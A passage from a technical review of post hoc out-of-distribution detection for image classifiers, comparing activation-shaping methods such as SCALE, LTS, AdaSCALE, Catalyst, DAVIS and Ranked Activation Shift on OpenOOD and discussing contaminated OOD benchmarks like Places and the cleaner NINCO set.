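D is a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far apart the ID and OOD distributions of the shaped values are. I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The bracket penalises shaped values that keep details of the original activation and rewards those that reveal whether the image is OOD, with the weights α and β setting the strength of the penalty and the reward. The shaped value can be random, and some randomness was optimal in all the simulations, but the practical method uses only its mean.

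For all three OOD distributions that they compare, the best function treats large activations similarly, and under a weak penalty this treatment resembles the function that Zhao and colleagues derived. The best functions differ mainly for small activations. If OOD activations are Gaussian, like the ID activations in the model, the best function increases over small values. If OOD activations follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the best function sets small values to zero, as ASH and VRA do. It also sets them to zero for a variant of the inverse Gaussian distribution that puts most OOD activations far from the ID mean.

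This suggests that pruning is worthwhile for some kinds of OOD data but not others, which could also help explain the conflicting results for ASH-P. However, the theory applies only loosely to ASH, because it treats every activation independently, whereas ASH sets its cut-off separately for each image. The theory also can't represent a scaling factor calculated from the whole image, so it can't show whether scaling is better than pruning.

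To cover all three cases, Mondal and colleagues propose a piecewise linear function with seven settings. It has three segments, can start below zero and can jump after the first segment. Percentiles of the ID activations determine where the segments meet, so the function adapts to networks whose activations have different ranges. An automated search chooses the settings that give the highest AUROC on ID and OOD validation images. In their tests of 21 methods, theirs was the only one to rank in the top three for every combination of dataset and network. However, choosing the seven settings requires OOD validation images and could overfit to them, while SCALE has only one setting to choose.

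## What have the methods after SCALE changed?

SCALE multiplies an image's activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of all the activations and s₂ is the sum of those above a fixed percentile p. Most later methods still give each image its own scaling factor, but compute it differently or apply it elsewhere. DAVIS changes the activations themselves, and Ranked Activation Shift replaces their values by rank.

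### LTS scales the logits

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leave the activations alone and multiply the logits by the square of s₁/s₂:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{(s_1/s_2)^2 f_i(x)}$$

Here s₂ covers only the largest 5% of the activations (p = 95). LTS needs no training data and no second forward pass. The factor multiplies the whole logit, including the constant b_k, so it can't change the order of the classes, which SCALE can occasionally do.

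The higher percentile makes up for most of the difference between the square and SCALE's much steeper exponential. In the rectified-Gaussian model of the activations, raising μ/σ from 0.5 to 1 increases SCALE's factor by 77% at p = 85. At p = 95, the same change raises s₁/s₂ from 5.4 to 7.1 and the square grows by 69%, whereas an exponential would grow fivefold. If real activations behave roughly like this, the two methods should give similar results, and Djurisic and colleagues mostly found that they do. The table shows average FPR95.

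| Network and ID data | OOD sets | ASH-S | SCALE | LTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | 22.80% | 20.05% | 19.92% |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | the same four | 38.67% | 38.04% | 32.65% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | OpenOOD, near | 62.03% | 59.76% | 59.26% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | OpenOOD, far | 16.86% | 16.53% | 16.88% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | six sets | 15.05% | 12.57% | 12.13% |
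| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | six sets | 41.40% | 38.99% | 37.55% |

Only the MobileNet-v2 result is a clear improvement. Djurisic and colleagues claim that LTS outperforms all existing methods on the four ImageNet sets, but they leave out the combination of DICE and ReAct, which averaged 31.64% on MobileNet-v2 in the earlier ASH experiments.

They also combine LTS with ReAct by computing the factor first, then clipping the activations, then scaling the logits. They present this as a large benefit, and it is one for ReAct, whose FPR95 on the ResNet-50 falls from 30.72% to 19.74%. But LTS alone already had 19.92%, and on MobileNet-v2 the combination is worse than LTS alone (33.57% against 32.65%), so someone who already uses LTS has little reason to add clipping.

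Djurisic and colleagues recommend the 5% setting after trying different values on the test sets. The same value was best for five ImageNet networks and for DenseNets trained on three datasets, so tuning on the test sets probably inflates the results very little.

Regmi (2025) retested LTS in *AdaSCALE* and again found it nearly tied with SCALE on a ResNet-50. On near-OOD sets, FPR95 was 68.01% for LTS and 67.76% for SCALE; on far-OOD sets, it was 22.20% and 21.44%. LTS's small advantage on CIFAR-10 did not reappear. Its near-OOD FPR95 there, averaged over two networks, was 55.71%, compared with 53.00% for SCALE.

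### AdaSCALE chooses a percentile for each image

SCALE and LTS use the same percentile for every image. Regmi's method, AdaSCALE, raises the percentile for images that seem in-distribution and lowers it for the others. A higher percentile leaves fewer activations in s₂, so the scaling factor grows.

To judge whether an image seems in-distribution, AdaSCALE changes a small part of it and measures how far the largest activations move. Regmi found that they move more on OOD images, perhaps because those images produce high activations more or less by accident. The method has six steps:

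1. Run the network to get the activations h, and compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each pixel value.
2. Take the 5% of pixel values with the smallest gradients and shift each by 0.5 in the direction of its gradient.
3. Run the network on the changed image to get new activations h′.
4. Compute

$$Q' = 10 \sum_{j \in \text{top } 1\%} |h'_j - h_j| \; + \sum_{j \in \text{top } 5\%} \max(0, h'_j)$$

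   where both groups contain the units with the largest original activations.

5. Find F, the share of stored ID images whose Q′ is no higher than this image's.
6. Set p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min), and compute s₁/s₂ from the original activations with this percentile.

The variant AdaSCALE-A then multiplies the activations by exp(s₁/s₂), as SCALE does. AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by the square, as LTS does.

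For a worked example, take two images with the same ten activations:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.8, 3.0

With so few units, the first sum in Q′ covers only the largest activation and the second covers the two largest. Suppose p_min is 60, p_max is 90, and ten stored ID images have Q′ values of 5.0, 5.5, 6.1, 6.6, 7.0, 7.5, 8.2, 8.8, 9.6 and 11.0. Changing the pixels lowers the largest activation from 3.0 to 2.9 in the stable image and from 3.0 to 2.4 in the unstable one.

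| | Stable image | Unstable image |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest activations after the change | 2.9 and 1.8 | 2.4 and 1.8 |
| First sum | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second sum | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Q′ | 10 × 0.1 + 4.7 = 5.7 | 10 × 0.6 + 4.2 = 10.2 |
| F | 2 of 10 = 0.2 | 9 of 10 = 0.9 |
| Percentile p | 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 84 | 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 63 |
| Activations in s₂ | 1.8, 3.0 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.8, 3.0 |
| s₁/s₂ | 8/4.8 = 1.67 | 8/6.3 = 1.27 |
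| Factor exp(s₁/s₂) | 5.3 | 3.6 |

If both images have logits of 2 and 1 and the constants b_k are zero, the energy score is 10.6 for the stable image and 7.1 for the unstable one. SCALE would give them the same score at any percentile, because their activations are identical.

The second sum in Q′ works against the first, since it tends to be higher for ID images. Regmi says that without it, an OOD image with a large shift could get too large a factor. By the steps above, however, a large shift lowers the percentile and so makes the factor smaller. The second sum still helped in the experiments, lowering near-OOD FPR95 slightly on a ResNet-50 (from 59.65% to 58.98%) and much more on EfficientNetV2-L, a larger convolutional network (from 73.18% to 53.78%).

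### How much AdaSCALE gains, and how it was tuned

Regmi tested on the OpenOOD sets for ImageNet, adding ImageNet-O to the near-OOD group and Places to the far-OOD group. Each cell gives FPR95 in percent, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD.

| Network | Energy score | ASH | SCALE | AdaSCALE-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.32 / 42.72 | 69.47 / 24.69 | 67.76 / 21.44 | 58.98 / 17.84 |
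| ResNet-101 | 72.32 / 44.30 | 65.24 / 26.18 | 63.87 / 22.54 | 57.96 / 18.51 |
| DenseNet-201 | 75.85 / 48.95 | 92.83 / 33.50 | 71.56 / 33.17 | 61.28 / 28.01 |
| RegNet-Y-16 | 62.80 / 32.47 | 82.51 / 59.65 | 67.09 / 32.16 | 47.91 / 21.37 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 82.86 / 74.48 | 94.85 / 96.56 | 89.70 / 89.63 | 53.78 / 37.61 |

On near-OOD sets, AdaSCALE-A beats SCALE by 6 to 10 points for the first three networks and by far more for the last two, where SCALE does worse than the plain energy score. These are large improvements for a post hoc method, especially since earlier shaping methods had helped least on near-OOD images.

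AdaSCALE-A's results on CIFAR are less impressive. On CIFAR-10, its near-OOD FPR95, averaged over a WideResNet and a DenseNet, was 43.07%, about 10 points better than SCALE's 53.00% but nearly the same as the softmax score's 43.18%. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score was better, at 55.64% against AdaSCALE-A's 57.33%. But AdaSCALE-A had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on both datasets.

The ResNet-50 results also isolate the effect of varying the percentile. If p_min and p_max are both 85, AdaSCALE-A is identical to SCALE. Lowering p_min to 80 cuts near-OOD FPR95 from 67.76% to 58.98%. A range of only five percentile points can have this large an effect because the exponential is steep. In the rectified-Gaussian model with μ/σ = 1, the factor is 9.6 at p = 80 and 17 at p = 85.

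The same steepness makes the results sensitive to the upper limit, p_max. Raising it from 85 to 90 increased near-OOD FPR95 to 69.47%, worse than SCALE, although AUROC rose slightly, from 78.98% to 79.68%. The best values of p_min and p_max also differ between networks: 80 and 85 for the ResNet-50, 90 and 95 for DenseNet-201, and 60 and 99 for EfficientNetV2-L. Regmi tuned these limits separately for each network and dataset, but chose the other five settings in a single search on the ResNet-50 with OpenOOD's automatic tool, which uses OOD validation images. A simpler version, which fixes p_min at 60 and tunes only p_max, did nearly as well. Its average FPR95 over eight ImageNet networks was 62.29% for near-OOD and 32.72% for far-OOD, compared with 61.17% and 30.11% when both limits were tuned.

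AdaSCALE needs very little stored ID data. With 10 ID images instead of 5,000, near-OOD FPR95 on the ResNet-50 was 59.69% instead of 58.97%. Its main added computation is a second forward pass and a gradient. Regmi states that changing random pixels removes the need for the extra forward pass, but step 3 requires the activations of the changed image however the pixels are chosen. Choosing them at random saves only the gradient computation, and it raised near-OOD FPR95 by one point, to 59.97%. Changing the 5% of pixel values with the largest gradients raised it to 67.31%, which eliminates nearly all of the gain over SCALE.

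The shift is a weak signal by itself. When Regmi used the first sum in Q′ as a score, near-OOD FPR95 was 79.81%, worse than the energy score. The shift seems to help because it adds information that the logits and the ratio s₁/s₂ lack. Blurring the test images reduced AdaSCALE-A's near-OOD lead over SCALE from about 9 points to 5, while JPEG compression left it almost unchanged.

Regmi also tested the methods on networks trained with ISH, the fine-tuning method from the SCALE paper. ISH again improved SCALE on a ResNet-50, lowering near-OOD FPR95 from 67.76% to 65.68%, but on a ResNet-101 the rate rose slightly, from 63.87% to 64.30%. AdaSCALE-A improved with ISH on both networks, reaching 57.43% on the ResNet-50 and 54.66% on the ResNet-101.

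### Catalyst and DAVIS use the values before pooling

In the convolutional networks discussed so far, each penultimate activation is an average. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of values, called a channel, for each penultimate unit. The values show how strongly a feature appears at each position in the image, and pooling replaces them with their mean. A channel with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 and one with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 both have a mean of 1, but their maxima are 4 and 1, and their standard deviations are 1.73 and 0.

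Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, argue that the discarded information can help to detect OOD images. Catalyst takes one statistic t_j from each channel (the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum), caps it at c, and adds up the results to get a factor for the energy score:

$$\gamma(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min(t_j(x),\, c), \qquad S_{\text{new}}(x) = \gamma(x)\, S(x)$$

If three channels have maxima of 4, 1 and 2 and c is 3, the factor is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and an energy score of 5 becomes 30. Unlike SCALE's factor, this one also grows with the overall size of the activations.

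The table shows average FPR95 on the four usual ImageNet sets and the six usual CIFAR sets. The Catalyst results are for the statistic with the lowest FPR95 on each network.

| Network and ID data | ASH-S | SCALE | Catalyst | Catalyst + ReAct | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.83% | 21.89% | 28.42% | 17.02% | mean |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 30.25% | 28.06% | 29.12% | 24.26% | standard deviation |
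| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 38.68% | 34.28% | 33.15% | 29.33% | maximum |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20.96% | 21.05% | 16.59% | 13.19% | maximum |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 49.52% | 48.10% | 45.96% | 34.66% | maximum |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 11.71% | 19.88% | 10.71% | 8.42% | maximum |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Catalyst alone is about 6.5 points worse than SCALE, and beats it only when combined with ReAct. On CIFAR, Catalyst alone beats SCALE, and clipping improves it further.

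The ResNet-50 result also doesn't support the argument about lost information. The combination did best with the mean, at 17.02%, compared with 17.46% with the standard deviation and 17.64% with the maximum. The mean is the ordinary penultimate activation, so the best result uses nothing that pooling discards. The argument fits CIFAR-10 much better. On the ResNet-18, Catalyst alone had an FPR95 of 24.85% with the mean and 16.59% with the maximum.

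Hassan and colleagues also offer a proof that Catalyst widens the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score. It assumes that the factor is uncorrelated with the energy score and that its average is at least 1 for both groups and no lower for ID images than for OOD images. But a constant factor of 10 meets these conditions and widens the gap without changing FPR95. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method works. In them, the factor computed from the standard deviation or the maximum beat the energy score even when used alone.

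Catalyst runs the network only once, but it needs stored ID statistics because it sets c to a percentile of the ID values, as ReAct does. Hassan and colleagues chose the percentile without OOD data by testing how well each candidate separated ID images from copies with added noise. They found only marginal gains over SCALE on a near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

When Hassan and colleagues ran the older methods, SCALE again beat ASH-S on all three ImageNet networks in the table. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-101, however, ASH-S was about 8 points better than SCALE, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported the opposite for that architecture. The two groups' networks also gave different results with the plain energy score (22.41% and 26.55%), so the ranking may depend on the particular trained network. For AdaSCALE, Hassan and colleagues compared Catalyst with Regmi's published figures instead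 of running the method again.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, use the same channel statistics but put them in the feature vector itself. DAVIS replaces each penultimate activation with one of

$$h_j(x) = \mu_j(x) + \gamma\,\sigma_j(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_j(x) = \max_j(x)$$

where μ_j, σ_j and max_j are the mean, standard deviation and maximum of channel j, and γ is now a fixed setting. With γ = 0.5, the channel with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 gets an activation of 1.87 and the uniform channel stays at 1. The trained last layer then computes the logits from these new activations, although it learned its weights from averages.

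As motivation, Hassan and colleagues plot each unit's difference in average activation between CIFAR-10 and Textures. The difference is larger for maxima than for means, but part of that is inevitable because a maximum is never smaller than the mean and larger numbers tend to have larger differences. Their plots of the energy scores are better evidence, since the ID and OOD distributions overlap less when the scores use maxima.

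DAVIS works best combined with other methods. On a ResNet-50 and five far-OOD sets, adding DAVIS to SCALE lowered FPR95 by about 8% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 20% to 18.4%. The relative reductions against the best earlier method were 6.37% on DenseNet-121, 5.69% on MobileNet-v2 and 20.05% on EfficientNet-B0. On near-OOD sets, the ResNet-50's FPR95 fell by only 2.56%. DAVIS needs no second forward pass, and Hassan and colleagues chose its settings without OOD validation images. The version that uses maxima has no settings of its own.

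### Ranked Activation Shift keeps only the order

Guglielmo and Masana propose Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), which replaces activations instead of scaling them. RAS sorts the activations of each ID training image from smallest to largest and averages the sorted lists position by position. This gives a profile μ₁ to μ_m, where μ₁ is the average smallest activation and μ_m is the average largest. For a test image, RAS replaces the smallest activation with μ₁, the second smallest with μ₂, and so on up to the largest, then computes the energy score.

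Suppose the profile is 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0, and a test image has the activations 0.2, 5.0, 0.6 and 0.1. RAS changes them to 0.4, 2.0, 0.9 and 0.1. It lowers the extreme value of 5.0, as ReAct would, but it also raises two of the smaller values. Guglielmo and Masana report that lowering and raising each contribute to the improvement.

After this step, every image has the same set of activation values, and only their assignment to units differs. Results with ASH-RAND had already suggested that much of the useful information lies in which units are strongest. RAS also keeps the order of all the units, but it removes every difference in activation size between images, so the ratio s₁/s₂ becomes the same for all of them.

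RAS has no setting to tune. It needs a stored profile, but a small number of unlabelled ID images is enough to build one. The table compares RAS with tuned versions of ASH-S and SCALE on the OpenOOD sets, with near-OOD and far-OOD sets averaged together. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent.

| Network and ID data | Energy score | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.00 / 48.24 | 82.90 / 77.47 | 85.18 / 71.77 | 90.24 / 40.16 |
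| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.15 / 56.26 | 81.52 / 54.29 | 81.29 / 54.60 | 82.09 / 52.31 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 87.51 / 45.01 | 90.51 / 38.15 | 90.29 / 38.89 | 89.51 / 36.70 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.03 / 50.46 | 89.68 / 35.05 | 90.42 / 34.02 | 86.55 / 40.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 76.76 / 72.29 | 56.18 / 81.21 | 59.05 / 79.70 | 83.78 / 46.87 |

RAS is clearly behind on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the network on which most shaping methods were developed, as we would expect if s₁/s₂ is especially informative there. But of RAS, ASH-S and SCALE, only RAS beats the energy score in every row. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC is barely higher than the energy score's, though FPR95 falls by 8 points. EfficientNet-B0 doesn't set negative activations to zero, which makes the ratio s₁/s₂ unreliable, but RAS doesn't depend on the sign of the activations.

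The ResNet-50 row also confirms an earlier result from Guglielmo and Masana. Averaged over the same five sets, Xu and colleagues' FPR95 values are 33.8% for SCALE and 34.9% for ASH-S, within about 0.2 points of the earlier ones.

In the theory behind SCALE, Xu and colleagues assumed that μ/σ, the mean of the activations divided by their standard deviation, is higher for ID images than for OOD images. Guglielmo and Masana measured this ratio for the four networks of the main OpenOOD tests (the first four rows of the table) and found the opposite in three of them. In those three, the largest activations also made up a bigger share of the total for ID images for most percentiles, which would give ID images the smaller scaling factor. Yet SCALE has a higher AUROC than the energy score on three of the four networks, so it must have helped on at least two networks where the assumption fails. The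 tuned percentile might be one at which ID images still get the larger factor. Otherwise, SCALE's improvement on those networks needs a different explanation.

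## Do the shaping methods lead on shared benchmarks?

Activation shaping leads on ImageNet in independent tests, but ASH does much worse than the plain energy score on CIFAR-10. The main evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same conditions. They trained three ResNet-18 networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used a standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

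### Energy and shaping in OpenOOD v1.5

Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| Energy score | 87.58 / 91.21 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
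| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 80.77 / 80.39 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| DICE | 78.34 / 84.23 | 79.38 / 80.01 | 81.78 / 90.80 | 73.07 / 90.95 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| ASH-S | – | – | – | 79.63 / 96.47 |
| SCALE | – | – | – | 81.36 / 96.53 |

The last two rows come from Xu and colleagues, who developed SCALE. Their ImageNet results for the softmax score, the energy score and ReAct match those of Zhang and colleagues exactly, so the rows are comparable. Guglielmo and Masana's run of SCALE gave nearly the same average, so SCALE's lead on this network doesn't depend on who runs the test.

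In their tests, SCALE's average AUROC was about 5 points lower than the energy score's on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point higher on CIFAR-100.

The energy score also looks weaker here than in the original paper. It beats the softmax score on far-OOD images in all four columns, but on near-OOD images only for CIFAR-100. Its results are always within 0.6 points of those for the maximum logit.

Shaping helps less with near-OOD images on ImageNet too. Replacing the energy score with SCALE cuts the far-OOD error by about two thirds (from 10.5 to 3.5 points below a perfect AUROC) but the near-OOD error by less than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

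### Why does ASH fail on CIFAR-10?

In the original tests with a DenseNet-101, ASH-S raised average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 2 points. In OpenOOD, ASH lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by more than 12 points for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The two evaluations used different test sets, networks and methods for choosing the percentile p.

**Test sets.** OpenOOD adds near-OOD images and leaves out the LSUN and iSUN scenes, on which ASH-S had done well. But its far-OOD group still contains house numbers and textures, where ASH-S had cut the DenseNet's FPR95 by more than 30 points. If ASH-S had worked as well on the new network, the far-OOD average probably would not have fallen by 12.7 points.

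The ResNet-18 architecture alone doesn't explain ASH's failure, because the ImageNet-200 networks are also ResNet-18s and ASH improves their far-OOD AUROC by 3 points. Hassan and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 20.96% for ASH-S with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on the six older test sets. A single unlucky training run doesn't explain the failure either, since ASH's standard deviation over the three runs was 1.0 points for near-OOD and 2.6 for far-OOD. However, all three runs used the same training recipe, and a different recipe could produce activations that suit ASH better. The recipe is my best candidate for the main cause, but none of these experiments varies it alone.

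Djurisic and colleagues probably chose the pruning percentile p on the test sets, whereas OpenOOD provides 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes for tuning on CIFAR. Tuning matters, because Guglielmo and Masana's tuned ASH-S averaged 82.90%, while the ASH results in the table average 77.4%, although the table may use a different variant of ASH.

A very small percentile would have prevented most of the loss. With p near 0, ASH-S prunes almost nothing and s₁/s₂ is close to 1, so it scales the activations of every image by nearly the same factor, about 2.7. The images then rank roughly as they do under the maximum logit, which has AUROCs of 87.52% and 91.10%. The best setting for this network may therefore be one that effectively switches ASH off.

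ASH's advantage over the energy score also grows steadily with the number of classes:

| ID data | Classes | Near-OOD change | Far-OOD change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −12.3 | −12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −2.7 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | −0.1 | +3.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | +2.3 | +6.3 |

Image size also changes, and the last row uses a different architecture, so the number of classes may not be the cause. But someone with a ten-class problem has little reason to expect the gains reported for ImageNet.

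### Rivals that use distances, subspaces or probabilities

Besides KNN and the Mahalanobis detector, which measure distances in feature space, three other post hoc methods compete with shaping:

- **ViM** finds the subspace in which ID features mostly vary and measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside it. It subtracts a multiple of that length from the energy score.
- **Relative Mahalanobis** takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single cluster fitted to all the training images.
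- **GEN** computes a kind of entropy from the softmax probabilities, using a small exponent so that slight departures from 0 and 1 count for more.

The format is the same as before. The GEN result is from Xu and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
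| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| GEN | – | – | – | 76.85 / 89.77 |

KNN, ViM and relative Mahalanobis all beat the energy score and every shaping method on CIFAR-10. The order reverses on ImageNet-1K, where KNN and ViM do 4 to 5 points worse than the softmax score on near-OOD images, and ViM's far-OOD result, though good, is a point below ReAct's. GEN improves on the energy score by only 1.0 and 0.3 points.

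Rival methods can also lose their advantage on a new benchmark. The plain Mahalanobis detector clearly beat the energy score on CIFAR-100 in Liu and colleagues' tests, but in OpenOOD its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 22 points lower than the energy score's.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark, and attribute this partly to inconsistent evaluations in earlier work. They find that post hoc methods do best on ImageNet-1K, while methods that change the training do best on CIFAR. For example, LogitNorm, which normalizes the logits during training, reaches 92.33% and 96.74% on CIFAR-10.

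Some changes to training also work well with shaping. With AugMix's altered training images, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.17% to 82.16%. Zhang and colleagues describe augmentation and post hoc methods as complementary, but their results support this mainly for near-OOD images. All six augmentation methods they tried improved ASH's near-OOD result, but five of them worsened its far-OOD result.

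### OOD images that contain known classes

Part of the error in these tables comes from the test images. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of the thousand ImageNet classes, even in the background. By that standard, 59.5% of the images from Huang and Li's Places set were not OOD.

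Some of these images come from a class that overlaps with an ImageNet class, such as hayfield in Places and hay in ImageNet. Others accidentally include an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes, or a plate next to a table knife.

Contamination limits how low FPR95 can go. Suppose an ideal detector flags every true OOD image and accepts 95% of the images with known objects, just as it accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. On Places, where 59.5% of the "OOD" images contain known objects, its FPR95 would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or 56.5%. The third column below shows the same calculation for the OpenOOD sets, next to Xu and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50.

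| OOD set | Images with known objects | FPR95, ideal detector | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 76.54% | 67.72% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 45.77% | 11.90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 38.08% | 28.18% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 31.33% | 9.51% |
| NINCO | 0% | 0% | 60.59% | 51.80% |

SCALE's FPR95 on Textures is half that of the ideal detector, so SCALE must be flagging many pictures that contain known objects as out-of-distribution, which the benchmark counts as successes. (Even after removing four patterns that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", 20% of Textures is still contaminated and the ideal FPR95 is 19%.) ReAct's FPR95 of 33.85% on Places likewise means that it accepted at most 57% of the images with known objects.

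The older suite of iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures has the same problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't inspect SUN, but even if it contained no known objects, the ideal detector would average 20.8% over the four sets. SCALE (20.05%), LTS (19.92%) and Catalyst with ReAct (17.02%) all score below that, so differences between methods at this level are poor evidence of better OOD detection.

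Contamination can also penalise the stronger network. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, so the test counted an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the animal a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it was credited with detecting an OOD image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and retested a vision transformer. On Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for the softmax score and by 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis detector, so cleaning the data also changed the gap between the two methods.

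Their standard for contamination is strict. A system that has to name the main subject of a photograph should arguably flag the flying fox as out-of-distribution whatever is behind it, so not every image they count as contaminated is a mistake in the benchmark. It is harder to defend treating the hayfield images as out-of-distribution.

### Results on the clean sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from a large collection of plant, animal and fungus photographs, and checked every image themselves. They displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image to help them remember the thousand ImageNet class names. They deleted any image that contained, or might have contained, an object from an ImageNet class.

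The shaping methods keep their lead on clean data. Averaged over the three cleanest sets in OpenOOD (NINCO, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O), FPR95 is 43.3% for the energy score, 35.1% for ReAct, 31.0% for ASH-S and 29.8% for SCALE. The methods rank in the same order on the full benchmark, so contamination doesn't explain the ranking.

But most of that gain comes from iNaturalist's plant images. On NINCO alone, SCALE improves on the energy score by less than 9 points and still accepts half of the OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detection methods on NINCO with many networks and found that many of the methods did not consistently beat the softmax score.

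The contamination of SSB-hard also makes near-OOD detection look harder than it is. If its images with known objects scored like ordinary ImageNet images, even an ideal detector would have an AUROC of only 79.2% on that set and 89.6% on the near-OOD group as a whole. SCALE's 81.36% is about 19 points below 100%, but it would then be only about 8 points below the achievable maximum.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, including some that resemble the output of a broken camera. Surprisingly many detectors failed on these images, which should be the easiest to recognize as OOD. The failures were particularly common among methods that did well on natural images, so a good benchmark result doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch a simple hardware fault.

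### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, while scores based on features measure whether an image's features are far from those seen in training. In the paper's view, neither is the same as measuring whether the image comes from a different distribution, so better test data won't fix the mismatch.

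The argument about label uncertainty fits the softmax score better than the energy score. The energy score depends little on how the evidence is divided among the known classes, so it can still accept an image as in-distribution when several of those classes are plausible.

The argument about features applies to both, since a classifier doesn't have to learn what distinguishes its classes from everything else. The paper demonstrates this using a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7% on dogs.

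The paper tests how much information the features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from examples of both to separate ID from OOD features. It does this for four ImageNet networks, using iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD (a hand-curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes) as the OOD data. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID data. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any method based on the features.

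That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary, and SCALE's factor isn't a linear function of the activations. AdaSCALE and Catalyst also use information from outside the penultimate activations, so the oracle doesn't limit them. But if a linear classifier trained with the correct labels does poorly, a score designed without any OOD images probably won't do much better.

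In a second experiment, the paper reduced the features to the principal components that worked best for a given OOD set, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With a vision transformer, however, the components that were best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuned settings for shaping methods may transfer just as badly, especially if a method has many of them.

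The paper acknowledges that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and a far-OOD AUROC of 96.53% is a strong result. A score can be useful without measuring the right quantity, as long as the two are correlated on the images a system will actually meet. The objection is that nothing in ordinary training ensures this correlation. I think that is correct, and it explains why results vary so much from one network to the next.

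### A test on diseased apple leaves

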